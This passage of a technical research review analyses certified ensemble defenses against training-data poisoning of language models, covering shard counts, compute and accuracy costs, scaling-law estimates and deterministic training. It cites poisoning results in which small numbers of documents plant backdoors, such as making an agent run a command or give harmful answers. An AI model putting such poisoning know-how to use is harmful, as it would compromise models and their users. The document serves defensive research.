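| Pretraining: agent runs a command | about 500,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 2,000,000 |
| Fine-tuning: "Sure" | about 50 | about 101 | about 202 |
| Fine-tuning: German answers | 50 to 90 | 101 to 181 | 202 to 362 |
| Fine-tuning: harmful answers | 100 | 201 | 402 |

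The poison counts come from successful attacks on a single model trained on all the data. The proof assumes that one poisoned document is enough to compromise a base model, so an ensemble may in practice withstand many more poisoned documents than the proof guarantees.

A lead of half the votes is optimistic for difficult tasks. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the median lead was about 75 percent of the votes on handwritten digits with 1,200 shards, but only about 4 percent on CIFAR-10 with 250 shards. With a 4 percent lead, a radius of 250 would require more than 12,000 shards, and dividing the data that finely would reduce the lead further.

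The numbers in the table also hold only if the attacker adds new documents. Swapping an image, editing a Wikipedia article or commenting on an existing page counts as two changes, so covering 250 edited pages requires a radius of 500 and a unanimous vote of 1,001 base models. A developer could avoid this doubling by assigning pages to shards based on web address instead of content. An edited page would then stay in the same shard and affect only one vote.

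### Why percentages mislead

Certificates for image classifiers can look generous when researchers state them as a percentage. The median radius on CIFAR-10 was 9, so the certificate covers nine insertions, far fewer than the 250 documents that compromised the 13B language model. But nine images are 0.018 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the language model's training tokens, a share more than 100 times smaller.

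The radius cannot exceed half the number of shards, so a developer certifying against the poisoning of 0.018 percent of a billion documents would need a radius of 180,000 and at least 360,000 base models. If the developer keeps the number of shards fixed, the certified percentage falls toward zero as the data grows, while the attacker still needs only about 250 documents.

For a developer who states the radius as a count, the constant requirement is easier to defend against than a proportional one. If attackers needed 0.1 percent of the data, protecting a billion documents would take a radius of a million. If they need 250 documents, a lead of 501 votes is enough for a dataset of any size, and a larger dataset gives each base model more training text.

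The number of poisoned examples must also come from the same stage of training as the certificate. A radius of 250 fine-tuning examples provides no protection against 250 poisoned web pages in the pretraining data, so the relevant comparison for a fine-tuning certificate is the 50 to 100 examples that succeeded in fine-tuning. A radius of 90 requires at least 181 shards, so each base model would get about 550 examples from a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000, but only five or six from a dataset of 1,000. Dataset size therefore strongly affects whether a developer can use this defense, even though it makes little difference to the attacker.

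## The compute cost of training and running many models

Certifying an answer against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 base models. Sosnin and colleagues say that voting defenses require training and storing thousands of models and evaluating every one of them for each prediction. Storage and evaluation can be burdensome, but training all the base models can take the same compute as training a single model on all the data, or even less, because each base model sees only a small part of the data.

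### Training on disjoint shards

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at

C ≈ 6 × P × T

arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A finished model only has to predict, so running it costs about 2P operations per token.

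If a developer divides the T training tokens among k shards and trains a model of the original size on each, each run takes 6PT/k FLOPs. The k runs together take 6PT FLOPs, the same as training one model on all the tokens. Running the ensemble takes k times as much compute as running one model, because every base model has to process every token.

The developer can also shrink the models in proportion to their data, to P/k parameters each. Training one model then takes 6 × P/k × T/k FLOPs, and training all k takes 6PT/k, which is 1/k of the compute needed to train the single large model. Running all k small models takes 2P FLOPs per token, the same as running the large one. Shrinking the models also makes sense if the developer wants to keep the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

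The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10²² operations. If the data were split into 501 shards, each base model would get 519 million tokens, and training 501 models of the original size would take the same total. Shrinking them to 26 million parameters each would reduce the total to about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, but models that small would be far less capable.

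With full-size models, running the ensemble soon takes more compute than training it. A single model trained on T tokens has to generate about 3T tokens, or 780 billion in this example, before running it has used as much compute as training it. The ensemble of k models reaches that point after 3T/k tokens, or about 1.6 billion.

These formulas leave out the time it takes to start each training run. On a single GPU, Levine and Feizi's base models for CIFAR-10 each took 1.49 minutes to train with 50 shards, 0.58 with 250 and 0.30 with 1,000. The totals for all the models were about 75, 145 and 300 minutes, so training 20 times as many models took four times as long. Levine and Feizi attribute this to a constant overhead for each model. That overhead matters for shards of 50 small photographs, but it would be negligible for shards of 519 million tokens.

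The formulas also assume that the ensemble goes through the data as many times as the single model would. Ghitu and Wicker enforced this when they fine-tuned language models on human preferences, training the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 base models for 250.

### Methods that do multiply the training cost

Training takes more compute when several base models learn from the same example. In Finite Aggregation, each example reaches d models instead of one, so training takes d times as much compute. With d = 32, Wang and colleagues used 32 times the training compute of DPA to gain 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at radius 10 and only 0.6 points at radius 20. Halving d to 16 halved the compute and kept 2.4 of the 3.9 points. On MNIST with k = 1,200, d = 32 means training 38,400 base models, and the largest gain they reported at any radius was about 3 points. Rezaei and colleagues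 trained extra models on each shard, which also multiplied the training compute by 16 or 32.

The compute needed for bagging varies widely with the number and size of the samples. Training M models on random samples of m examples from a dataset of size N takes Mm/N times as much compute as training one model on the full dataset. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST using samples that add up to 100,000 images, or 1.7 times the training set. If each model had used a tenth of the dataset, training would have taken 100 times as much compute as one model. The hash-based version by Chen and colleagues also lets the developer choose the number and size of the samples separately. When their product equals the size of the dataset, the samples are disjoint, so no example is used to train more than one model.

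Bagging can require running fewer models than partitioning, which needs at least 2r models for a radius of r. A bagging ensemble only needs enough models to estimate the vote shares reliably. If 100 models trained on samples of 100 MNIST images all agreed, the formula from Jia and colleagues would certify the answer against roughly 320 modified images, with a 0.1 percent chance of error. With 1,000 models in agreement, the figure would rise only to about 400. DPA would need at least 640 models to certify against 320 insertions. However, each bagging model learns from only 100 images, and a few dissenting votes lower the certified radius more in a smaller ensemble.

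Randomized smoothing takes far more compute to train. *RAB* (2020) describes a version for backdoors in which the developer adds random noise to every training image, trains a model on the noisy images, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The models then vote. The guarantee covers trigger patterns up to a certain size, measured by how much they change the images. Since every model trains on a noisy copy of the whole dataset, training 1,000 models takes 1,000 times as much compute as training one. For nearest-neighbor classifiers, *RAB* avoids this by replacing the sampling with an exact calculation, but for neural networks the developer has to train all the models.

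Levine and Feizi avoided a similar increase in compute in their defense against changed labels. Training every base model separately on all the photographs would have multiplied the compute by k, but the base models share features from one large network, which the developer trains only once. Predictions also take little extra compute, because the large network processes each input once and only the small linear classifiers run k times.

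| Method | Training compute (one model = 1) | Compute per prediction (one model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| k disjoint shards, full-size models | 1 | k |
| k disjoint shards, models shrunk to 1/k | 1/k | 1 |
| k linear classifiers on shared features | about 1 | about 1 |
| Finite Aggregation | d | kd |
| Bagging | Mm/N | M |
| Smoothing with M noisy copies | M | M |

### Shrinking the models in practice

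Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested how much of the theoretical saving is achieved on real hardware. They used ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes), with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Their single model was a wide version of ResNet-50, a standard image classification network. For DPA, they divided the width of each layer (the number of values it computes at each position) by the square root of k. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so each base model should need about 1/k as much computation per image as the single model.

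| Shards (k) | Base width | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single model) | 128 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

Training became faster, but by much less than the formula predicts. With 16 shards, it should have taken about 20 minutes but took 2.9 hours. Classifying the validation images took almost six times as long as before, though it should have taken no longer. Using 16 full-width models would have been slower still, at about 218 seconds.

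Wang and Feizi attribute the gap to the parts of the network whose computation doesn't shrink with the square of the width. The last layer, which computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width, so it accounts for a larger share of the total in narrower networks. Batch size also matters. When the GPU processed 128 images at a time instead of 512, the 16 models took 119.4 seconds and the single model took 14.8 seconds. Small networks probably leave much of a GPU idle unless it processes many inputs at once.

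The last layer would be a larger obstacle for language models, which have to score every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 256, this layer has 12.8 million parameters, about half of a 26-million-parameter base model. In an ensemble of 501 such models, each would need its own last layer.

### Waiting for 500 votes

Organizations that fine-tune a pretrained model can't easily shrink it, because they need its abilities. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 adapters for a 1-billion-parameter language model that chooses which software tool to call. Training and setting up the ensemble took less than two hours on one GPU. But answering a request took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model, as one would expect if the 500 models ran one after another.

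Ghitu and Wicker point out that running the models in parallel would bring the delay back to 0.3 seconds. But each answer would still use about 150 seconds of GPU time, enough for a single model to answer 500 requests. They consider the hardware needed for real-time responses infeasible with this many shards.

Better software might reduce the total somewhat. A GPU generating text for one user spends much of its time reading weights from memory. Because all 500 models share the backbone's weights, a program that reads those weights once and applies them for many adapters together could be faster than one that runs the models in sequence.

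Restricting the adapters to the last few layers saves more computation. An adapter in the first layer changes the input to every later layer, so no two models can share any computation. Ghitu and Wicker also trained adapters for only the last 3 of the 16 layers. The first 13 layers then run only once per token, which reduces the number of layer evaluations from 8,000 to 1,513, or by a factor of 5.3. They measured a speedup of up to 5.9 times, or about 25 seconds per request, but accuracy fell from 67 to 54 percent and the certificates became weaker.

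Token-by-token voting also slows text generation, because all models have to vote on one token before any of them can start on the next. Each token therefore takes as long as the slowest model needs. Faster chips shorten each step but don't remove the wait. If each model had an independent 1 percent chance of being delayed on any given token, an ensemble of 500 would have at least one delayed model on about 99 percent of tokens.

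The developer can sometimes skip the last votes. If the first 350 of 500 models all vote for the same token, that token will win by at least 200 votes however the other 150 vote. That lead is enough for a radius of about 100. Collecting the remaining votes could raise the radius to as much as 250.

Voting on whole phrases instead of single tokens means the models wait for one another less often. Each model might write five tokens on its own before the ensemble compares the results. Ghitu and Wicker estimate that this cuts the computation for ruling out a specific harmful sentence to a fifth. As phrases get longer, the models more often produce different wordings, which splits the vote and weakens the certificate.

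### Memory and storage

A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An ensemble of 501 full-size copies needs about 13 terabytes, while 501 models that are each 1/501 of that size need 26 gigabytes in total. Adapters are also small, and 500 of them with 1 million weights each add 500 million weights to a backbone of 1 billion.

Temporary memory can be the tighter limit. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read to avoid recomputing them, and models with different adapters usually can't share these results. In a model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, the results typically take about 0.13 megabytes per token. 500 models each processing 1,000 tokens would therefore need about 65 gigabytes, more than the 48 gigabytes on the type of GPU that Ghitu and Wicker used. If the models shared their first 13 layers, the total would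 fall to about 12 gigabytes.

### Retraining and tuning

Partitioning reduces the compute needed for small updates. To remove one document from the training data, a developer has to retrain only the base model that learned from it, which takes about 1/k of the compute needed to train the ensemble. Removing 250 documents spread randomly across 501 shards would require retraining about 197 base models. A new web crawl adds text to every shard, so the developer would have to retrain every base model. Changing k also requires retraining them all, because the documents move to different shards.

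Developers normally try several learning rates and other settings. Trying ten settings on the full ensemble takes ten times as much compute as training it once. Tuning on one shard and copying the settings to the rest takes less, but a poisoned example in that shard could then influence every base model, and the proof holds only if it can affect just one. A developer can avoid this by tuning on separate trusted data. Tuning each shard independently is also safe, but it again takes ten times the compute.

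### Distilling the ensemble into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of other models. Running the student takes no more compute than running any single model, so distillation would remove the largest part of an ensemble's compute use if the certificate also applied to the student.

Distillation can preserve an ensemble's ordinary behavior well. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on data from each of several sources, generated new training answers from what those models agreed on, and trained a student on these answers. In one experiment, two sources both taught their models to end answers with a joke, but each also taught its model to begin with a different unwanted word. Voting at every token, the models added the joke to 305 of 320 answers, and the student added it to 301. Neither produced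 the unwanted words. These results are empirical, and Narang and colleagues do not prove a certified radius for the student.

In principle, a student model trained on an ensemble's labels can be proven robust to poisoning. Suppose the ensemble labels a set of inputs that the attacker can't influence, and the student learns only from those inputs and the winning labels. If every label has a certified radius of at least r, an attacker who changes up to r examples in the original data can't change any labels, so the student's training data stays the same. The student also stays the same, provided its training is deterministic and its starting weights don't depend on the poisoned data. Every answer the student gives would then have a certified radius of at least r, even on inputs where the ensemble's vote is close.

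The student's certified radius, r, is the smallest radius among all the labels, and thousands of inputs almost always include a close vote. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with 50 shards, 2.3 percent of CIFAR-10 test images had a correct answer but no certificate against even one inserted training photograph. If a developer used all 10,000 test images for distillation, the student's certified radius would be zero.

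Discarding the close votes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer keeps only images with a radius of at least 5. An attacker who lowers the radius of one image from 5 to 4 removes it from the student's training data, and the proof no longer applies. The proof would still hold if no image had a radius near the cutoff, but a large set almost certainly contains some that do.

One poisoned example can also produce many wrong labels, because it may corrupt a base model's vote on every image and so flip the label wherever the vote is close. Wang and colleagues calculated that a single insertion could turn at most 1.36 percent of the ensemble's answers on CIFAR-10 from right to wrong. At that rate, a distillation set of 10,000 images could gain up to 136 wrong labels, and the student would need its own defense against them. If the developer protected it by partitioning the distillation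 data and training several students, the result would be another ensemble.

Narang and colleagues' method departs from the conditions of the proof in two more ways. It combines the models' probabilities instead of counting votes, so even a slight change in one model can alter the text the student learns from. It also takes the prompts from the source datasets, so an attacker who contributes an example adds a prompt to the student's training data.

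A developer could still use a student to speed up the ensemble without relying on it for the guarantee. The student drafts the next few tokens, and each base model checks the whole draft in one pass, which is faster than generating it token by token. The developer keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the ensemble's vote, substitutes the winning token, and the student continues from there. If each base model votes for its most likely token, the text is identical to what token-by-token voting would produce, so its certificates remain valid even if the student is poisoned. The base models still have to process every token, but they synchronize once per draft instead of once per token.

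## The accuracy lost by dividing the training data

Splitting a dataset into k disjoint shards does not necessarily increase the computation needed for training, but each base model trains on only 1/k of the examples. Each model then makes more mistakes, and voting can correct only some of them.

### Which mistakes a vote corrects

Suppose 16 models classify a photograph of a husky. If each model recognizes most huskies and makes occasional, independent errors, the wrong votes are scattered across other labels and "husky" wins. The votes on handwritten digits worked this way. But if every model was trained on too few dogs to tell a husky from a malamute, and most of them predict "malamute", then "malamute" wins. Adding more models of the same kind only makes that wrong result more certain.

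Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, give this distinction a formula. When M models average their predictions, the expected squared error is

error = bias² + variance / M.

The variance measures how far individual models scatter around their average prediction, and the bias measures how far that average is from the truth. Averaging a hundred models reduces the variance to a hundredth but doesn't change the bias. The formula comes from random-feature regression, a simplified stand-in for a neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer. Proofs in that setting show that one large model has a lower error than an ensemble of the same total size, and that more training data always helps if the training is well tuned. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, more data or larger models usually reduced the error more than extra ensemble members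 did.

In that analysis, all members train on the same data. Models trained on separate shards also vary because they see different examples, and voting cancels some of that variation too. Voting doesn't remove the errors the models share, which tend to grow as the shards shrink.

Making the models more different doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes small language models trained with a penalty that pushes their predictions apart. The ensemble's prediction error depends on the average error of its members minus the spread between their predictions. The penalty made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but the individual models' errors grew enough to cancel 93 to 106 percent of the benefit.

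### Accuracy on a thousand classes

Wang and Feizi also measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. Top-100 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the model's 100 highest-ranked ones, a much easier task. They computed the ensemble's top-100 accuracy by letting each base model vote for 100 classes.

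| Shards (k) | Images per shard | Top-1, one base model | Top-1, vote | Top-100, one base model | Top-100, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,000 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 427,000 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 90.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 320,000 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 85.71% | 91.95% |
| 7 | 183,000 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 81.20% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 142,000 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 77.33% | 86.85% |
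| 16 | 80,000 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 72.27% | 83.17% |

With three shards, top-1 accuracy falls from 52.53 to 35.92 percent, and the ensemble can certify an answer against at most one inserted image. With 16 shards, accuracy falls to 18.29 percent, and the limit is eight inserted images. Voting adds 3 to 8 percentage points to the top-1 accuracy of a single base model, compared with a total loss of 34 points at 16 shards. Top-100 accuracy falls much less and is still 83.17 percent with 16 shards, so the models can usually narrow a picture down to 100 labels even when they can't name it exactly.

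The base models were also narrower than the single model, but another of Wang and Feizi's measurements suggests that this explains little of the lost accuracy. When they trained a network of the width used for four shards on all the images, it reached 50.72 percent accuracy, less than two points below the wider network. The same network reached 24.02 percent when trained on a quarter of the images. Some of that drop may come from shorter training, since every model went through its data 20 times and a smaller shard meant fewer weight updates.

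### Estimating an affordable number of shards

Since voting adds little when the base models are poor, Wang and Feizi recommend choosing k so that each base model is already about as accurate as the developer wants the ensemble to be. The largest such k is the data-to-complexity ratio:

k ≈ (examples in the dataset) / (examples needed to reach the target accuracy).

This is the N/n of the lethal dose conjecture, except that n is now the amount of data the developer's own learning method needs, which may be more than the best possible method needs.

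To estimate the ratio, a developer can train one model on half of the data, another on a quarter, and so on, until the accuracy drops below the target. Suppose the target on ImageNet is a top-100 accuracy of 90 percent. A model trained on a third of the images reaches 90.92 percent and one trained on a quarter reaches 85.71 percent, so the estimate is three shards, although the vote still meets the target with four. For a target of 80 percent, the estimate is seven shards, although the vote reaches 83.17 percent with 16. The estimates are low because they ignore the accuracy gained by voting, which is larger on easier tasks. For a top-1 accuracy of 50 percent, the ratio is close to 1, so the developer can't split the data.

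The method takes little compute. Training one base model on a seventh of the images took 0.4 hours, while training all seven models took 3.0 hours. But the method estimates only accuracy on clean data, and a certificate also needs a wide vote margin. The trial runs should also use trusted data, for the same reason as when tuning other settings.

### A scaling law for language models

A first estimate of how the same division would affect language models doesn't require training 501 of them, because researchers have found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.1 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 12 percent, and a loss of 4.4 to about 1.2 percent.

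Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for this curve in 2022 to more than 400 training runs, in the work that established the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. With P for the number of parameters and T for the number of training tokens, it reads

L(P, T) = E + A / P^α + B / T^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

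The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors and positions of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the exponents. With the new constants, the formula gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, instead of the roughly 70 that had contradicted the original paper's own advice.

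| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The ratio of 20 also holds up well under other tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three interpretations of the original models' sizes, differing by up to 15.2 percent, and got about the same ratio from each.

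### Splitting 260 billion tokens

Dividing the 13-billion-parameter model and its 260 billion training tokens into 501 base models leaves each with about 26 million parameters and 519 million tokens.

For the single model, the corrected formula gives a loss of

1.8172 + 0.146 + 0.139 = 2.10,

and for a base model trained on one shard,

1.8172 + 1.272 + 1.353 = 4.44.

Dividing both the data and the parameters by 501 multiplies the second term by 501^0.3478, or 8.7, and the third by 501^0.3658, or 9.7. These factors don't depend on the size of the corpus, but both terms start smaller with a larger corpus, so multiplying them adds less to the loss.

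If the corpus instead has 15 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure for current models, each of 501 shards has about 30 billion tokens. That is enough to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, corrected fit | Loss, original fit | Within the range of the fitted runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 260 billion tokens | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.10 | 2.07 | Yes |
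| One of 501 shards | 26 million | 519 million | 4.44 | 4.29 | No, too small |
| All of 15 trillion tokens | 750 billion | 15 trillion | 1.88 | 1.80 | No, too large |
| One of 501 shards | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 2.43 | 2.43 | Yes |

All the losses in this table are predicted by the formula, which was fitted to runs with 5 to 500 billion tokens and models of up to about 16 billion parameters. The loss of 4.44 is therefore an extrapolation to a shard with a tenth of the data used in the smallest run. The loss of 2.43 is more reliable. It is higher than the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, so a developer who splits 15 trillion tokens into 501 shards gets base models weaker than a single model trained on less than 2 percent of the same corpus.

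The data-to-complexity ratio leads to the same conclusion. For every base model to be as good as that 13-billion-parameter model, each needs 260 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens then supports 57 shards and a radius of at most 28. Certifying against 250 documents would require 130 trillion tokens.

The table gives the loss of one base model, and combining 501 of them should lower it. The formula can't be used to calculate by how much, but experiments with models trained on the same data suggest that the gain is small compared with a gap of 2.3. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their outputs. Eight models lowered the loss from 3.57 to 3.32, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.27 as more models are added, even with settings chosen for large ensembles.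 Models trained on disjoint shards differ more from each other and might gain more, though language model ensembles built from random splits have given weak results so far.

### Getting more out of a small shard

The formula is for a single pass over the training text. A developer with a small shard and spare compute can train on the shard many times. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this on sets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, a range that includes the 519-million-token shard.

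With ordinary settings, repetition soon made the models memorize their training text, and the best loss on 200 million tokens was 3.75. Raising weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength prevented this. The loss then kept falling as the models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Reaching that limit with the ordinary settings would have taken 2.29 times as much text. Combining strong weight decay with ensembles raised the factor to 5.17, but this figure is for infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the ordinary settings would have with 3.75 times as much text.

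Interpolating along their fitted curves gives a best loss for 519 million tokens of about 3.4 with ordinary settings and 3.1 with strong weight decay. These losses are not strictly comparable with the Chinchilla formula's because the text and tokens differ, but 4.44 is probably too pessimistic for a developer who can train large base models and make repeated passes over the data. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each of the 501 shards for eight passes takes about 1.7 × 10²² operations, slightly less than training the single 13-billion-parameter model. Running the ensemble takes 54 times as much compute as running the single model.

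Using a larger base model on a small shard helps less than the Chinchilla formula suggests. The formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so it predicts that a shortage of data hurts small and large models equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens, and found that the shortage hurt larger models more. They also found that training a model to predict the next token from text with some words masked, as well as from the intact text, gave a benefit equivalent to about 1.3 times as much data.

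Ensembles within a shard are compatible with the certificate, because a poisoned document still reaches only one shard's models, which share a single vote. The developer can also replace the ensemble with a single student model trained partly on its output. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of the original tokens and text generated by eight models. The student reached a loss of 3.36, preserving 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. If each shard has its own student and no data crosses between shards, the argument for the vote margin still applies.

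These techniques don't completely close the gap to a single model, because they can also improve a model trained on the whole corpus. Kim and colleagues' curves predict roughly the same gain in data efficiency at every corpus size.

### Rare facts and rare skills

Average loss can hide which predictions get worse when the training data is divided. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from common patterns of grammar and phrasing, and every shard contains many examples of these patterns. On ImageNet, splitting the data reduced accuracy on the exact label much more than on the rough category, and the effect on text should be similar. A base model would still write fluent sentences but would have learned fewer details.

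Accuracy on a fact then depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the corpus. Suppose 100 documents mention the birthplace of a minor composer. If they are assigned at random to 501 shards, they reach about 91 of them, and about 410 base models are trained without the fact. Even if all 91 models trained on it answer correctly and the others give many different answers, the radius is at most 45. If the others all give the same plausible answer, such as the capital of the composer's country, the ensemble outputs that answer instead. On average, a fact has to appear in about 3,400 different documents before every shard contains it, and a model may need several examples to learn it.

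Dividing the data could also weaken skills that depend on a small part of the corpus. A programming language that makes up 0.01 percent of a 260-billion-token corpus has 26 million tokens, or about 52,000 in each shard. With the same percentage of a 15-trillion-token corpus, each shard would have about 3 million. Only an experiment could show how much ability a model would lose by training on one shard.

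A better defense may not exist for isolated facts, because learning them resembles the pure memorization task for which Wang and colleagues proved their conjecture. In that task, an attacker needs to alter only about as many examples as the dataset contains for the targeted input. If 100 documents give the composer's true birthplace and an attacker adds 250 that give the same false one, a learner that has only the text has more evidence for the false answer. A defense would need other information, such as which sources are trustworthy.

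### Is there data to spare?

The calculation for 260 billion tokens assumes that the single model needed all of its data, but many developers train on far more data than a model needs. They prefer smaller models trained on more text because every use of a finished model takes compute, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains. Kim and colleagues put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio.

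At that ratio, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens goes with a model of 7.5 billion parameters, for which the corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.03. If the corpus is split into 100 shards and the models stay at full size, each model gets 150 billion tokens, still 20 per parameter, and the predicted loss rises only to 2.16. With 501 shards it rises to 2.30. The 100-shard ensemble could certify predictions against at most 50 inserted documents, and the 501-shard ensemble against at most 250. The predictions for the shards lie within the range of the original runs, but the prediction for the whole corpus is an extrapolation.

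This is the best case for splitting a pretraining corpus, but the resulting ensemble takes much more compute to run. The developer chose a small model to save compute on each answer, and the ensemble runs 100 or 501 models of that size instead of one.

Redundancy can also make splitting less harmful. If thousands of pages explain photosynthesis in different words, every shard will have several explanations. Exact copies don't help, because a hash of the content sends identical documents to the same shard. Developers can't count on the supply of text to keep up with compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. Partitioning saves compute but leaves each model with less data, which is becoming the scarcer of the two.

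A model that starts from pretrained weights needs less new data. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. With ordinary settings and 73 billion tokens, its average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 39.2 percent. With better settings and 4 billion of those tokens, it reached 35.8 percent. The smaller run used about an eighteenth of the data and scored 3.4 points lower, although the better settings might also have improved the larger run.

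## Requirements of the proof that large training pipelines break

The vote-margin proof requires a base model to cast the same vote if an attacker leaves its shard alone. For this to hold, training must produce the same model every time it runs on the same shard, each document's shard must depend only on that document, and nothing in one shard may influence training on another. The developer must also count attacks in the same unit they assign to shards. Levine and Feizi could meet these conditions with small photographs and short training runs, but a typical pretraining pipeline meets none of them by default.

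### Getting the same model twice

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. In single precision, for example, (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶ (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, *DASH*, 2026). Training software splits such sums across many GPUs and across the processors on each one. In the fast version of one common attention program, each processor adds its part of a gradient to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order varies from run to run. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the order changes with the number of GPUs, and that the software may choose among several multiplication programs by timing them.

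The differences can grow during training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites evidence that two runs of the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models. In that case, F(D, x) has no single value for a certificate to guarantee.

A developer can force a fixed order, but this slows training. Qiang and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of that attention program reduced the speed of its gradient calculation by up to 37.9 percent. Their better scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before. Other parts of training usually slow down little. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2 percent overhead for deterministic training in Megatron Core, a library for large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large language model trained with deterministic programs throughout. Its developers gave each processor its own storage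 for partial sums, added these sums in a fixed order, and describe the overhead as minimal.

Getting identical results on different types of hardware is harder. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat a training step on another type of processor and get the same bits. Training on 48 GPUs was about five times slower than with an optimized standard program. Rhyner and colleagues reduced the overhead for 4-bit arithmetic. Their method checks which sums involve no rounding, because those give the same result in any order, and calculates the rest exactly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with identical results. In tests on three models, each step took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer at the larger input sizes.

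The certificate needs only the less demanding kind of determinism, because the developer can fix the hardware and settings for each shard. Partitioning makes this easier because each base model can be small. Splitting a 15-trillion-token corpus into 501 shards leaves about 30 billion tokens per shard, and a base model of 1.5 billion parameters fits on one GPU, so no sums have to be computed across GPUs. At the speed per GPU that Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary training on one machine, training on one shard would take nearly ten days.

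The order of the training data has to be repeatable too. Wang and Feizi sort examples by their hash values, which is faster than comparing whole examples.

The finished models also have to vote the same way each time. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the answer. Rhyner and colleagues report that an early set of programs that avoid this took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long to run. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), later work reduced the overhead to about 34 percent. An ensemble has this overhead in addition to the compute needed to run k models.

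### A certificate for random training

A developer without deterministic training can still aim for a probabilistic certificate: a new run on poisoned data would very probably give the same answer. This requires the random effects in each base model's training to be independent of those in the others. Suppose a developer trains all k base models twice on the same data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the winner's lead over a given rival is smaller in the second run by more than √(4k × ln(1/ε)) votes with probability at most ε. An attacker who changes r shards can reduce the lead by another 2r, so the certificate holds when

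2r < lead − √(4k × ln(1/ε)).

With 1,002 base models and a 0.1 percent chance of error, the square root is about 166 votes. A lead of 501 votes then certifies robustness to 167 inserted documents instead of 250. This bound is pessimistic if most base models would vote the same way in every run. But the chance of error applies to only one input and one rival, so it adds up over many answers.

Training runs that share a cluster may not be independent, because a poisoned document that slows one run could change the timing, and therefore the rounding, in another. Randomness in training is less of a problem for bagging because its certificate already relies on estimated probabilities, as Wang and Feizi note.

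### How one document can reach hundreds of shards

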